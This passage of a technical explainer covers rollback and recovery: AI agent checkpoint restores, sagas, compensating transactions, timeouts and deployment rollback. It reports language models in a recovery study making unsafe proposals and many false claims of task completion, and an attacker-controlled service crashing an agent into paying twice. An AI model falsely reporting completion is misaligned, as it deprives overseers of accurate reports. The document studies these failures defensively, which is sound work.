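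The agent's memory is also part of the state. An Anthropic toolkit for building agents can rewind files while leaving the conversation intact, so the model still has a record of edits that no longer exist. According to *Rewind sessions for agents*, a page in the manual for Google's Agent Development Kit, the kit leaves cancelled requests out of what it sends to the model after a rewind, but developers are responsible for restoring external systems. The model can therefore lose its record of changes that still exist in those systems.

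If the trip agent rewinds to a point before it booked the flight, its state will no longer match the airline's records, which still include the booking. This is the same inconsistency as between the booking and budget programs, except that the airline won't roll back its records to match.

### Paying twice after a restore

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what an agent does after a checkpoint is restored. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob 500 dollars. The agent creates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a service that confirms receipts, but Bob controls the service, and its reply crashes the agent. The framework, the software on which the agent runs, automatically restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent requests the payment again with a new reference, so the bank doesn't recognize it as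 a repeat and pays Bob a second time, for a total of 1,000 dollars.

The tests used Claude Code's command-line program with the language model Qwen3-32B instead of Anthropic's own, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The checkpoint came after the agent verified the payment but before it paid. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

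The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but not how often they would happen in practice, because the experiment covered one fairly small model and a checkpoint in the most dangerous place. Zheng and colleagues attribute the duplicates to the language model's unpredictability. Even with the randomness setting at zero, rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output, so a restored agent may not repeat its earlier request word for word. This breaks log-based recovery's assumption that execution is repeatable.

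But the duplicates may have a simpler cause. The agent generated its reference after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it. A conventional program that generated a random reference at that point and kept no other record would also pay twice. The trials don't distinguish between the two explanations, which call for different remedies. If the lost reference is the cause, the framework can store it where a restore won't erase it, then reuse it. Reusing the reference isn't enough if the model also changes the request, for example by splitting the payment into two transfers of 250 dollars.

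Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated or leftover tool actions in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and found none that guaranteed that an external action would run exactly once. In LangGraph, tools ran again when an agent resumed. CrewAI users reported emails going out twice, and n8n users reported repeated charges after retries. The list draws largely on bug reports and forum posts, so it gives no failure rates. Some entries, such as a voice framework that ran its tools twice, don't involve restoring a checkpoint. Still, the reports make the laboratory result more believable, because developers had run into similar duplicates without an attacker.

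The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a record of every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with that record. If the request meant the same thing as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the stored reply and send nothing to the bank. If it differed, for instance in the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues did not build ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be tricked. The model would also have to distinguish a repeated payment from a second one that the user wants, and the two may look identical.

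They also found that a restore can bring back an approval the agent has already used, so the service that accepts approvals needs its own record of which ones have been used.

The framework can provide part of the protection without a second model. Following the output commit rule, it can write the payment's reference to disk before sending the request, in a record that no restore rewinds. Google's kit already keeps cancelled requests in its log for auditing, although it no longer shows them to the model. If a restored trip agent had to read such a record before acting, it would find the flight and hotel bookings with their confirmation numbers, and could keep or cancel them instead of booking again.

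## Sagas and compensating actions

The trip program can cancel what it has booked, even though it can't lock the airline's seats or restore the hotel's database. In a saga, a program commits its steps one at a time and keeps a compensation, such as a cancellation, ready for each. Sagas are now used mostly in programs that work across several services or companies, but they began as a way to speed up a single database.

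### Long transactions and their locks

Suppose a bank adds monthly interest to 720,000 accounts in one transaction that takes two hours. The database locks each account when the transaction reaches it and keeps the lock until the transaction commits. A customer whose account is updated first can't withdraw money for almost two hours, and if the program fails in the last minute, the database undoes all the updates.

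In *SAGAS* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a long-lived transaction into a sequence of short ones. If each account gets its own transaction, the database holds each lock for about a hundredth of a second, and withdrawals can run in between. But the whole job is then no longer a transaction. If the computer crashes after 300,000 accounts, those customers keep their interest and the other 420,000 have none.

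A saga restores part of what the split removed. The programmer writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step Tᵢ, and a saga of n steps then ends in one of two ways:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ: every step commits.
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some j from 0 to n − 1: the first j steps commit, and then their compensations commit in reverse order.

In the trip, T₁ is the flight, T₂ the hotel, T₃ the car and T₄ the emails. If the car company refuses, T₃ never commits, so j is 2 and the sequence is T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁. If the airline refuses, j is 0 and there is nothing to compensate for.

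This guarantee is weaker than a transaction's. Other programs can see and use the result of T₁ while the saga is running, and the compensations may not restore the original state. In *Beyond the saga pattern*, a talk on the pattern's origins, Friedrichsen (2024) quotes the 1987 definition, in which a compensation undoes a step only "from a semantic point of view". Suppose the trip program books the last seat on the flight, and the airline turns another customer away before the program cancels. Cancelling frees the seat, but the other customer may have gone elsewhere.

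Not every long job splits well into steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem advised looking for natural divisions, such as the separate real-world actions that a job represents, or parts of the database with few rules linking them. Interest payments are easy to divide because one account's interest doesn't depend on another's. A report that has to add up all the accounts as they stood at noon is hard to divide because withdrawals between the steps would change the total.

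### Going back and going forward

After a failure, a saga can use backward recovery, which compensates for every finished step, as in the trip example. It can also use forward recovery, which keeps the finished steps and runs the remaining ones. When the bank's computer restarts, it should continue with the next account instead of reversing 300,000 interest payments. To make this possible, the program has to save its own state at savepoints between the steps.

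Pure forward recovery requires no compensations, but it works only if no step can fail permanently. It therefore suits interest payments but not hotel bookings, because retrying a booking does not free a room in a full hotel. Friedrichsen calls forward recovery a very powerful idea that people usually ignore.

The system can also combine the two by compensating only for the steps since the last savepoint, then restarting from there. Suppose the trip program sets a savepoint after booking the flight. When the car company refuses, the program cancels the hotel, returns to the savepoint and looks for a hotel within walking distance of the meeting. The traveller loses the 50-dollar fee but keeps the flight. Unlike System R's savepoints, a saga's savepoints can follow steps that have already committed.

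Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* gives similar advice for a travel website. If a hotel has no room, the site should offer the customer another hotel in the same city before it cancels any flights, and let the customer decide. In *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001), the programmer lists the alternatives in advance, such as a trip with a rental car or, failing that, a limousine to and from the hotel.

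In a saga, "backward" describes the direction in which the program works through its list of steps. But Colombo and Pace's 2011 survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, which traces compensation to work by Davies in 1973, describes it as a form of forward recovery, because a refund corrects the present state and leaves the evidence of the charge in place.

### The coordinator's log

A saga needs a coordinator that logs its progress, so that the saga can continue after a crash. The pseudocode below shows a coordinator for the trip and assumes that the companies accept idempotency keys. The coordinator waits for each log record to reach the disk before it moves to the next line.

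```
RUN
  log "trip started"
  for each step, in order:
      log "step started", with the request and a new key
      send the request with that key; resend it if no reply comes
      if the reply is yes:  log "step done", with the confirmation number
      if the reply is no:   log "step refused", then TURN BACK
      if time runs out:     TURN BACK
  log "trip complete"

TURN BACK
  log "turning back"
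  for each step with a "started" record, latest first:
      if the log has "step refused" or "step undone": skip the step
      if the log does not have "step done":
          resend the request with its old key until a reply comes
          log the reply; if it is no, skip the step
      send the cancellation, always with the same key, until it succeeds
      log "step undone"
  log "trip cancelled"

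AFTER A CRASH, for each trip not yet complete or cancelled
  if the log has "step refused" or "turning back": TURN BACK
  otherwise: RUN, skipping finished steps and reusing the logged keys
```

The coordinator has to write "step started" to the log before it sends the request. If it sent the request first and then crashed, the hotel might hold a reservation that isn't in the log, and nobody would cancel it. The coordinator should also log the confirmation number, because it will need that number to cancel the reservation.

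Suppose the coordinator restarts and finds that the log ends with "hotel started". The outcome is uncertain, so the coordinator sends the request again with its original key. Cancellations need a key for the same reason. If the hotel refunds 250 dollars and the coordinator crashes before writing "undone", it will send the cancellation again after restarting, and the hotel must not refund another 250.

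The 1987 design avoided this problem because everything happened inside one database. A database can commit a step and the record of its completion together, so the log always shows whether a step finished. Friedrichsen points out that the steps of such a saga didn't have to be idempotent.

McCaffrey (2017), in *Distributed Sagas*, a talk that adapts the method to steps on separate machines, goes through the awkward case record by record. Her example is also a trip, but the coordinator can book the hotel, the car and the flight at the same time and takes the payment last. The car company refuses while the flight request is still unanswered. The coordinator turns back and looks up each step in its log:

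| Step | Records in the log | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | Nothing |
| Car | Start, abort | Nothing |
| Hotel | Start, end | Cancels the hotel |
| Flight | Start | Sends the booking again, waits for the confirmation, then cancels the flight |

Sending only the cancellation for a flight is risky, even though booking the flight just to cancel it seems wasteful. The cancellation might arrive before a booking request that the network has delayed. The airline would find nothing to cancel, then sell the seat when the booking request arrived. arc42, a reference site for software architects, describes the same race with payments, where a charge arrives after its refund.

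The airline can also prevent the race by recording the key of each cancelled booking and refusing the booking request if it arrives after the cancellation. The two messages can then arrive in either order. Friedrichsen requires this for sagas that span several machines, and arc42 recommends testing for it by delivering a compensation before the step it undoes.

Some companies don't recognise repeated requests, so the coordinator must not send them the same booking twice. Friedrichsen's solution is to roll back after the crash and send the cancellation immediately. The cancellation has to work whether or not the booking took place, and it is safe only if the original request can't still be in transit.

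Coordinators normally compensate in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs*, a theoretical paper from 2010, extends the rule to steps that ran in parallel, and its calculus runs their compensations in parallel too. Microsoft treats the order as a choice and suggests starting wherever an inconsistency would do the most harm. If the airline's free cancellation ends at midnight, the trip program should cancel the flight first, even though it booked the flight before the hotel.

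### The trip, cancelled

With this coordinator, the trip runs as follows when the car company refuses.

| Record in the log | What happens next | Dollars charged, less refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Trip started | | 0 |
| Flight started | The airline books the seat and charges 400 | 400 |
| Flight done | | 400 |
| Hotel started | The hotel books the room and charges 300 | 700 |
| Hotel done | | 700 |
| Car started | The car company has no car and refuses | 700 |
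| Car refused | | 700 |
| Turning back | The hotel cancels, keeps its fee and refunds 250 | 450 |
| Hotel undone | The airline cancels and refunds 400 | 50 |
| Flight undone | | 50 |
| Trip cancelled | | 50 |

The traveller has no bookings and has lost 50 dollars, which is within the limit they set in advance. The coordinator never started the email step, so the log has no record of it and the three colleagues have heard nothing. The card statement still shows two charges and two refunds.

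If the car company had not answered, the coordinator would have repeated the request until it learned the outcome. If a car had been reserved, the card would briefly have shown 820 dollars in charges. The coordinator would then have cancelled the car for free, and the traveller would still have lost 50 dollars.

When everything goes well, the three bookings take six messages, a request and a reply for each company, compared with twelve under two-phase commit.

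### Compensable, pivot and retryable steps

The emails come last because the program can't undo them, and there is a general rule behind this order. Zhang and colleagues build on a classification that Mehrotra and colleagues published in 1992:

- A compensable step is one that a later action can counteract after it has committed, such as a booking with free cancellation.
- A retryable step is certain to succeed if the program repeats it often enough.
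- A pivot step is neither. Their example is a non-refundable plane ticket, which the traveller can't return and which may never become available, however often the program tries.

In a bank transfer, for example, the withdrawal is compensable, because the bank can pay the money back, but it isn't retryable, because the account may be empty. The deposit is retryable, because an account usually has no upper limit. It isn't safely compensable when the two accounts are at different banks, because the recipient may have spent the money before the program tries to reverse the deposit.

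The withdrawal therefore has to come first. If the deposit then fails, the program can repeat it or return the money to the payer. If the deposit came first, the program might pay the recipient 100 dollars and then find that the payer's account is empty. Repeating the withdrawal wouldn't help, and the program couldn't count on getting the 100 dollars back from the recipient.

The same reasoning determines the order of steps in any saga. Until the pivot commits, the saga may have to turn back, so every step before the pivot must be compensable. After that it can't turn back, so every later step must be retryable. In the pseudocode, the coordinator could no longer run TURN BACK and would have to keep retrying the remaining steps until they succeed.

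Transactions in the class that Mehrotra and colleagues identified can have at most one pivot each. Suppose a program is booking a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket for a traveller. If the concert sells out after the program has bought the flight, the program can neither finish the plan nor undo it.

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* uses "pivot" more loosely for the point of no return, which may also be the last compensable step or the first retryable one. This is more practical because the designer can choose where to put that point. In the trip so far, the program books the flight, the hotel and then the car, and a refusal by the car company costs 50 dollars. If it books the hotel last, a refusal by any of the three companies costs nothing, because the flight and the car both have free cancellation. The hotel is then the pivot, and only the emails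 come after it. However, somebody else is slightly more likely to book the last room in the meantime.

This order also saves the programmer work. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (Richardson, 2019) states that a step needs a compensation only if a later step can fail for a business reason, such as a full hotel or a customer without credit. With the hotel last, the program needs no code to cancel it, provided the emails are retryable.

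Emails are not quite retriable, because a message to a dead address will bounce every time. A designer would probably leave the traveller to sort out a bounced email, since hardly anyone would want the whole trip cancelled over it. The classification also depends on the date. A booking with free cancellation until Friday is compensable on Thursday but may be a pivot by Saturday, so a saga that waits a week for approval can lose the ability to undo its earlier steps even if it runs no new ones.

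### One coordinator, or services that react to each other

The trip program directs everything itself, which software engineers call orchestration. In the alternative, choreography, there is no central program, and each service reacts to announcements from the others. Richardson explains both with the example of an online shop that gives its customers credit. One service manages orders and another manages customers, each with its own database.

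With choreography, as Richardson's *Pattern: Saga* describes it, the order service stores a new order as "pending" and publishes an event. The customer service receives the event, tries to reserve credit, and publishes the result. The order service then approves or rejects the order. With orchestration, the order service starts a coordinator, which stores the new order as pending, sends the customer service a request to reserve credit, waits for the reply, and approves or rejects the order.

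The difference between choreography and orchestration is small with two services but grows with the number of steps, because in choreography no single program contains the whole sequence. If each service in a chain of ten has to listen for the failure of every later one, the chain needs 45 connections (9 + 8 + … + 1), and a new service at the end adds ten more. Microsoft recommends choreography for simple sequences with few services, but warns that it becomes hard to follow which service responds to what. It recommends orchestration for complex sequences, although the coordinator requires extra code and is one more thing that can fail.

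A failed saga coordinator does less harm than a failed coordinator in two-phase commit. Each company has already committed its own step and holds no locks, so the hotel can keep selling its other rooms. But the traveller has 700 dollars tied up in half a trip until the coordinator restarts and reads its log.

Another reason Friedrichsen prefers a coordinator is that services without one have to handle lost, repeated and late messages themselves, so programmers write the same code in every service, mixed in with the business rules. He objects that most popular explanations of sagas assume that the network and the message system always work.

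In both arrangements, a service has to change its database and send a message about the change, and it may crash between the two. The customer service might reserve the credit but crash before sending the message, leaving the order pending forever. arc42 recommends a transactional outbox, a table in the service's own database. The service writes the message to this table in the same transaction as the change, and a separate process sends it later. If that process crashes, it may send a message twice, so the receivers again have to detect duplicates.

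Choreography wouldn't work for the trip because the airline would have to listen for announcements from a car rental company and cancel seats in response. A program that uses other companies' services has to coordinate the saga itself.

### From one database to workflow engines

Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted the database itself to manage sagas, but they also described how to add sagas to a database without this feature. According to Friedrichsen, the program would store its progress in ordinary tables. A background process, the saga daemon, would scan the tables after a crash to find unfinished sagas. Many later systems have the same basic design.

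Researchers soon extended the model. Garcia-Molina, Gawlick and colleagues (1991), in *Modeling Long-Running Activities as Nested Sagas*, let a step itself be a saga. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, turned the rules into formal logic to prove properties of sagas and derive variations by changing one rule at a time. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, applied compensation to groups of separately owned databases, some of which had no prepare operation.

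Sagas were originally used to shorten the time that locks were held in a single database. They were later used between separate systems, where, as Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* points out, a shared lock has high overhead and can be impossible to get when the network fails.

In the 2000s, companies began to connect their systems through web services, and compensation became part of an industry standard. IBM and Microsoft merged their languages for describing business processes into one, usually called BPEL. The standards body OASIS took it over in 2003 and published its current form as *Web Services Business Process Execution Language Version 2.0* (2007). In BPEL, a programmer groups steps into a scope and attaches a compensation handler to it. A process can then compensate all the completed scopes inside a larger one, or only a chosen scope. Oracle's *Using Compensation After Undoing a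 Series of Operations* gives the example of a process that books a car and a hotel, finds no flight for the right day, and cancels both bookings.

McCaffrey brought sagas to microservices, applications that consist of many small services with separate databases. Many developers now leave the coordinator's work to a workflow engine, such as Cadence, which came from Uber, or its successor Temporal. According to an unsigned online guide to system design, these engines save the history of each running program, retry calls until they complete, and continue after a crash from where the program stopped. The engine gets back to that point through log-based recovery, which runs the program again from the beginning with the recorded results of the finished calls.

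A platform of this type replaces a saga's hand-written coordinator, although *Modernizing Long-Running Transactions for the Microservices Era* (Tornow, 2022) presents it as a replacement for sagas. The programmer still has to decide what counteracts each step and write the code for it, and the companies that receive the requests still have to tolerate repeats.

Newer research systems build the coordination into the programming tools. In *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025), the programmer lists the calls and their compensations, and the system makes all the calls in parallel. If one fails, the system compensates only for those that succeeded, assuming that a failed call changed nothing. That assumption is reasonable when a system controls all its own functions, but the trip program can't assume that a car company that hasn't replied has changed nothing.

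*Accompanist* (2026) runs sagas without a central coordinator. The programmer writes the whole exchange between the services as one program, and each service carries out its own part. When a step fails, the service undoes its earlier steps and broadcasts the failure so that the others undo theirs. Programmers can therefore read the whole sequence of a choreographed saga in one place. Designs such as SagaLLM and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) apply sagas to AI agents.

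## When compensation leaves traces or fails

Other programs can read the result of a saga's step and act on it before the saga starts cancelling its steps. Cancelling the step doesn't undo what those programs did. The cancellation can also fail, because it is a new request to a company that may refuse it or never reply.

A step's residue is whatever remains of it after its compensation has run. In the trip example, the hotel booking leaves a 50-dollar fee and two entries on a card statement. Residue in other people's records is harder to find, because the trip program has no record of who has read its bookings.

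### What others see in the meantime

A saga lacks the protection of database locks, which hide unfinished work, and Microsoft lists three errors that can result. Suppose the traveller's employer has a travel budget of 1,000 dollars, and several of its programs can read and change both the budget and the trip record.

In a dirty read, a program relies on a change that another saga may still reverse. Suppose the trip program records a hotel booking, and the expenses program reads it and pays the traveller a 100-dollar advance for meals. Then the car company refuses the rental, and the trip program cancels the hotel. The traveller still has an advance for a trip that isn't happening, and the saga has no step to recover it.

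In a lost update, one saga overwrites another's change. The trip program lowers the budget from 1,000 to 600 dollars for the flight. A colleague's saga then takes out 100 dollars for a train ticket, which leaves 500. When the trip fails, the program compensates by writing back the old figure of 1,000. The correct figure is 900, because the colleague still has the ticket.

In a non-repeatable read, two steps of a saga read the same item and find different values. The trip program reads the company's hotel limit of 300 dollars and chooses a hotel at that price. While the program is booking the flight, the finance department lowers the limit to 250 dollars. A later step reads the limit again and rejects the hotel.

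### Countermeasures

Later writers cite Frank and Zahle's *Semantic ACID Properties in Multidatabases Using Remote Procedure Calls and Update Propagations* (1998) for countermeasures to missing isolation. Microsoft recommends several such countermeasures for sagas.

A saga can mark a record as pending until the saga can no longer be undone. Microsoft calls this mark a semantic lock. The expenses program would read the mark on the hotel booking and withhold the advance. This works only if every program that reads the record also checks the mark. If the saga crashes, the mark stays until the saga restarts, and the other programs wait much as they would for a database lock.

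Commutative updates solve the budget problem. Two updates commute if they give the same result in either order. If the trip program compensates with "add 400" instead of "write 1,000", the budget goes from 500 to 900, which preserves the colleague's deduction.

The program can catch a change to the hotel limit by rereading the limit just before it books the hotel. If the limit is no longer 300 dollars, the program stops and chooses again. When the program is going to change the value it checks, the check and the change should be in one local transaction. Otherwise, another program can change the value between them.

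Sometimes reordering the steps is enough. If the trip program notifies the expenses program of the hotel only after all the bookings have succeeded, the expenses program can't pay an advance for a trip that the saga later cancels. This moves the update into a retryable step after the pivot, which Microsoft calls a pessimistic view.

Microsoft also suggests using sagas for updates that put little value at risk and distributed transactions for those that put a lot at risk. The employer might accept an occasional wrong figure in the travel budget but use two-phase commit to move salaries between two of its own databases.

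These measures don't extend to the airline, which may still turn customers away because of a booking that the trip program later cancels. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting software systems, companies typically respond by promising more than they have and betting that enough customers will cancel. Overbooking a flight is therefore partly a countermeasure too, but if too few customers cancel, a passenger with a confirmed seat is denied boarding.

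### When compensation gives the right result

The budget example suggests that a compensation is safe if it commutes with whatever happened in between. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, turned this idea into a theory. It deals with three things:

- T is the original transaction.
- D stands for the dependents, the transactions that used data T had written.
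- C is the compensation for T.

Suppose a transaction T runs, followed by the transactions D that depend on it, and then by C, which compensates for T. Korth and colleagues call the compensation sound if the final state is the same as the one D alone would have produced from the same starting state. Colombo and Pace restate this as a condition on the dependents, whose outcome must be the same whether T never ran or ran and was then compensated.

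The theory also requires that C exactly cancel T when nothing happens between them. This condition is easy to meet and doesn't guarantee much, because something usually does happen in between. But if C also commutes with D, soundness follows in two steps:

1. C and D can swap places, so T, D, C gives the same result as T, C, D.
2. T followed directly by C changes nothing, so T, C, D gives the same result as D alone.

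The swap must preserve what D reads as well as what it writes. A dependent that reads a balance to decide what to do generally does not commute with a compensation that changes that balance.

For example, a bank account holds 100 dollars, T deposits 50 by mistake, and C withdraws the 50. The table shows three possible dependents.

| What D does | After T | After D | After C | Balance if only D had run |
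|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits 20 | 150 | 170 | 120 | 120 |
| Adds 10 percent interest | 150 | 165 | 115 | 110 |
| Withdraws 120 if the balance covers it | 150 | 30 | −20 | 100 |

With the deposit, the compensation is sound. Adding 20 and subtracting 50 commute, so it doesn't matter that the deposit came in between.

If the bank pays interest before the compensation removes the 50 dollars, the customer keeps 5 dollars of interest on money that should never have been in the account. Removing the 50 dollars first would have left 110. A better compensation would find the interest payment in the log and take out 55. That compensation would be sound even though it doesn't commute with the interest payment, so commutativity is sufficient for soundness but not necessary. Korth and colleagues allow for such cases, with types of correct compensation that range from a traditional undo to special-purpose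 transactions written for one application.

The overdraft case is worse. Without the mistaken deposit, the bank would have refused the withdrawal. After C runs, the customer has 120 dollars in cash and the account is 20 dollars below zero. Changing the figure in the database can't repair this, because the money has left the bank. If the bank's software applies its overdraft rule to compensations too, it will reject C and the mistaken deposit will stay.

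Businesses often don't need full soundness. Under a looser standard, the final state may differ from the one that D alone would have produced, as long as it satisfies the rules that D alone would have satisfied. For example, the airline turned a customer away because the trip program had booked the last seat, which is empty after the cancellation. The compensation isn't sound, because that customer would have had the seat without the trip program. But the airline still hasn't sold more seats than it has, and it would probably accept the result. The overdrawn account doesn't meet even this standard if the rule is that no balance may fall below zero.

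The theory describes what happens when a compensation runs. Colombo and Pace found that every approach to correctness in their survey assumes that compensations succeed.

### When the compensation itself fails

A company may refuse a compensation because of the overdraft rule or because a deadline has passed. For example, the hotel's cancellation terms may change at midnight while the program is still trying to reach the hotel.

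A compensation can also succeed when it shouldn't have run. If a shop's program wrongly assumes that a charge went through and refunds the customer by ordinary bank transfer, the shop loses that money. The programming tutorial *Saga Pattern in .NET* covers the opposite mistake. A shop reserves stock and requests payment, but the payment request times out. If the program treats the timeout as a declined payment, it releases the stock and cancels the order, although the customer may have paid. The tutorial therefore allows the payment service to report a decline only when it has established that the payment failed.

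One failed compensation can hold up others. Colombo and Pace describe an online bookshop that reduces its stock count, packs the books and charges the customer, but then can't book a courier. It has to refund the customer and unpack the books before it raises the stock count again. If the unpacking fails, the shop notifies a human operator instead of raising the count, because the books are still in the parcel. Some formal languages let programmers write compensations for compensations, but Colombo and Pace say that real examples rarely, if ever, need them.

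Rolling back a long saga can fail fairly often even when each compensation is reliable. If ten compensations each succeed 99 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten succeed about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), so almost one in ten rollbacks would be left incomplete.

Retries reduce this problem when attempts fail independently. If each attempt fails 1 percent of the time, a compensation with k attempts fails with probability 0.01ᵏ, and all ten compensations succeed with probability (1 − 0.01ᵏ)¹⁰, shown in the middle column of the table. The last column assumes that half of the first-attempt failures are permanent, for example because a deadline has passed or an account has been closed.

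| Attempts per compensation | All ten succeed, if every attempt is independent | All ten succeed, if half the failures are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 95.1% |

In the last column, the second attempt removes nearly all the temporary failures, and the third makes almost no further difference. About one saga in twenty stays stuck no matter how many times the program retries.

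Temporary failures are often not independent either. If a payment company is down for an hour, three attempts within a minute are no more likely to succeed than one. An outage may also affect several compensations at once. If all ten go through the same payment company and nothing else can fail, all ten succeed 99 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent if they failed independently, but the other 1 percent of the time all ten fail.

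The figure of 99 percent may be too high. A saga compensates only after something has gone wrong, and the same fault may affect the compensations. If the car booking failed because the program's network connection was unreliable, the hotel and flight cancellations have to use that connection too. A designer can't learn much about this situation from how often cancellations succeed on an ordinary day.

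The trip's coordinator repeats a cancellation until it succeeds, which works when a service is temporarily down but not when the service rejects the cancellation. Microsoft advises that when only manual intervention can help, the system should raise an alert with as much information as possible about the cause.

### Working out what happened after a timeout

A timeout can mean that the request never arrived or that the reply got lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by AI agents, adds a third possibility, that the request is still on its way.

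Suppose the trip program sends its car request and gets no reply within ten seconds. It can look for the booking, repeat the request, wait longer, or ask a person to take over.

Looking for the booking is a sensible start, because it changes nothing. If the company's records show the booking, the request arrived and the program can cancel it. If they don't, the request may still be in a queue, or the booking may exist but not yet appear in the records, so booking again could leave the traveller with two cars.

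If the company recognises idempotency keys, the program can also repeat the request with its original key. But if the company has already deleted that key, it will treat the repeat as a new booking. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, add that the reply may be out of date. If somebody has cancelled the car since the first request, the company may still return its stored answer, "booked", so the program should also check the current state of the reservation.

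Without a key, waiting can make the lookup reliable. If the company guarantees to finish processing any request within 30 seconds, and its records lag by at most 10 seconds, the program can check at 10:00:40 and trust the answer. In general, the safe time to check is t₀ + Δ + λ, where t₀ is the time of the request, Δ the longest processing time and λ the longest lag in the records. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that without such a limit, checking alone can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once if requests may take effect late. It also notes that few services publish a limit. A programmer can guess one, but if a few requests take extremely long, some will exceed any limit the programmer chooses.

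The trip program no longer needs the car, so it doesn't have to decide at 10:00:40 whether to book again. It can check again an hour later or the next day and cancel any booking that has appeared, as long as cancellation is still free. A program that still needs the car has to either book again and risk having two bookings, or wait and risk having none.

Cancelling a duplicate action doesn't make it harmless. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counts every extra action, even those the agent later reversed, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". A customer whose card is near its limit may not be able to pay for dinner until the refund arrives.

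If none of this settles the matter before the deadline, a person has to take over. Zhu and colleagues recommend telling that person which requests the program sent, what is known, what is still uncertain, what remains to be done and which actions are permitted. The person can call the car company, which the program may not be able to do.

The program should also record the uncertainty. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running AI agents, if the system sends an action but gets no confirmed result, the action stays "unknown" after a crash. The system doesn't resend it blindly. It may look for a receipt if the service supports this, and it can flag the task as needing attention.

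### Testing how programs choose

Zhu and colleagues tested how well software chooses between these options. They wrote 20 simulated scenarios with problems such as expired keys, delayed lookups and half-finished batches. Many scenarios could have several hidden explanations for the same visible facts, which made 37 cases in all. The software could look something up, carry out an action, wait, compensate or hand over.

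Zhu and colleagues gave the software a list of everything the simulated services might do, including how each future attempt could turn out, but not which possibility was real. A safety check blocked any action that could add a duplicate or another violation under any remaining possibility, however unlikely. A case counted as completed only if the evidence showed, before the deadline, that the software had reached the goal safely.

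| Method | Cases completed, out of 37 | Simulated fees |
|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 2 | 0 |
| Look and wait before continuing | 28 | 191 |
| Fixed rules based on what each service supports | 28 | 192 |
| Choose the best next action | 28 | 195 |
| Plan up to six actions ahead | 28 | 188 |

Planning ahead saved four units in fees compared with the fixed rules, but took 9.5 seconds of total computing time instead of 0.14. With the safety check, fairly simple rules were good enough. The planner's nine unfinished cases included all three in which the service offered no lookup and both in which a request could take effect after the deadline. Better choices would not have helped much in those cases, because the services didn't provide the necessary evidence.

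The software reached the goal by the deadline in 30 cases, 28 of which counted as completed by the study's standard. In one of the other two, the action had worked but the software could not show that it had. In the second, the action took effect after its authorisation had expired.

In a second experiment, language models chose the actions. Zhu and colleagues ran two models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on a local computer, using the 29 cases not used in a pilot test. Each model attempted every case twice, once with the evidence and the available actions, and once with the planner's recommendation for the next action as well. It could make up to eight proposals, and the same safety check applied to all of them.

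| | Evidence only | Evidence and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts completed, out of 58 | 9 | 30 |
| Proposals made | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The recommendation raised the completion rate from 15.5 to 51.7 percent, and both models improved. In 21 of the 58 pairs of attempts, the model succeeded only with the recommendation, and it never succeeded only without it. Zhu and colleagues registered the comparison in advance, and their main test gave p = 0.0078, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain came from 8 of the experiment's 19 scenarios. In the other 11, the models did equally well with and without the recommendation.

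The experiment doesn't show that the models needed a planner, because Zhu and colleagues never gave them recommendations from the fixed rules, which had done just as well in the first experiment. The rules completed 28 of the 37 cases there, so they must have completed at least 20 of the 29 used in the second experiment, while each model completed 15 with the planner's help. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rules could make up to 96 decisions and the models only eight proposals. Still, it is a reason to leave recovery to ordinary code when programmers know how the services behave.

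Software outside these experiments usually has much less information to work with. A car rental company doesn't publish a list of everything its booking system might do after a timeout, so a programmer would have to write one. If the list leaves out a possibility and the system's replies don't reveal the gap, the safety check can approve a second booking while the first is still pending.

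## Rolling back a software deployment

Engineers also need a way to undo changes to the software itself. Suppose the airline installs a new version of its booking system that charges some customers twice. The airline can restore the previous version, which engineers call a deployment rollback. This stops further double charges, but the airline still needs compensating transactions to refund the customers who have already paid twice.

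New software versions are a common cause of incidents. According to Slack's *Deploy Safety*, the workplace messaging company found in 2023 that its own changes, mainly new code, had triggered 73 percent of the incidents customers noticed.

### How a new version reaches users

Large services usually release a new version in stages. If the airline has 200 servers, it might update two of them, watch for half an hour, then update twenty more and finally the rest. If the first two start producing errors, the airline reinstalls the old version on them. About 99 percent of requests never reach the faulty version.

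At Meta, the owner of Facebook, a program makes most of these decisions. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new version can first run in a test environment that receives copies of real traffic, then on a small group of machines that serve real users. At each stage, the program compares error rates, processor load and other measurements on the updated machines with those on machines still running the old version, because errors may rise on both at a busy hour. If the updated machines fail the check, most of Meta's release systems roll them back automatically, and some pause and call an engineer.

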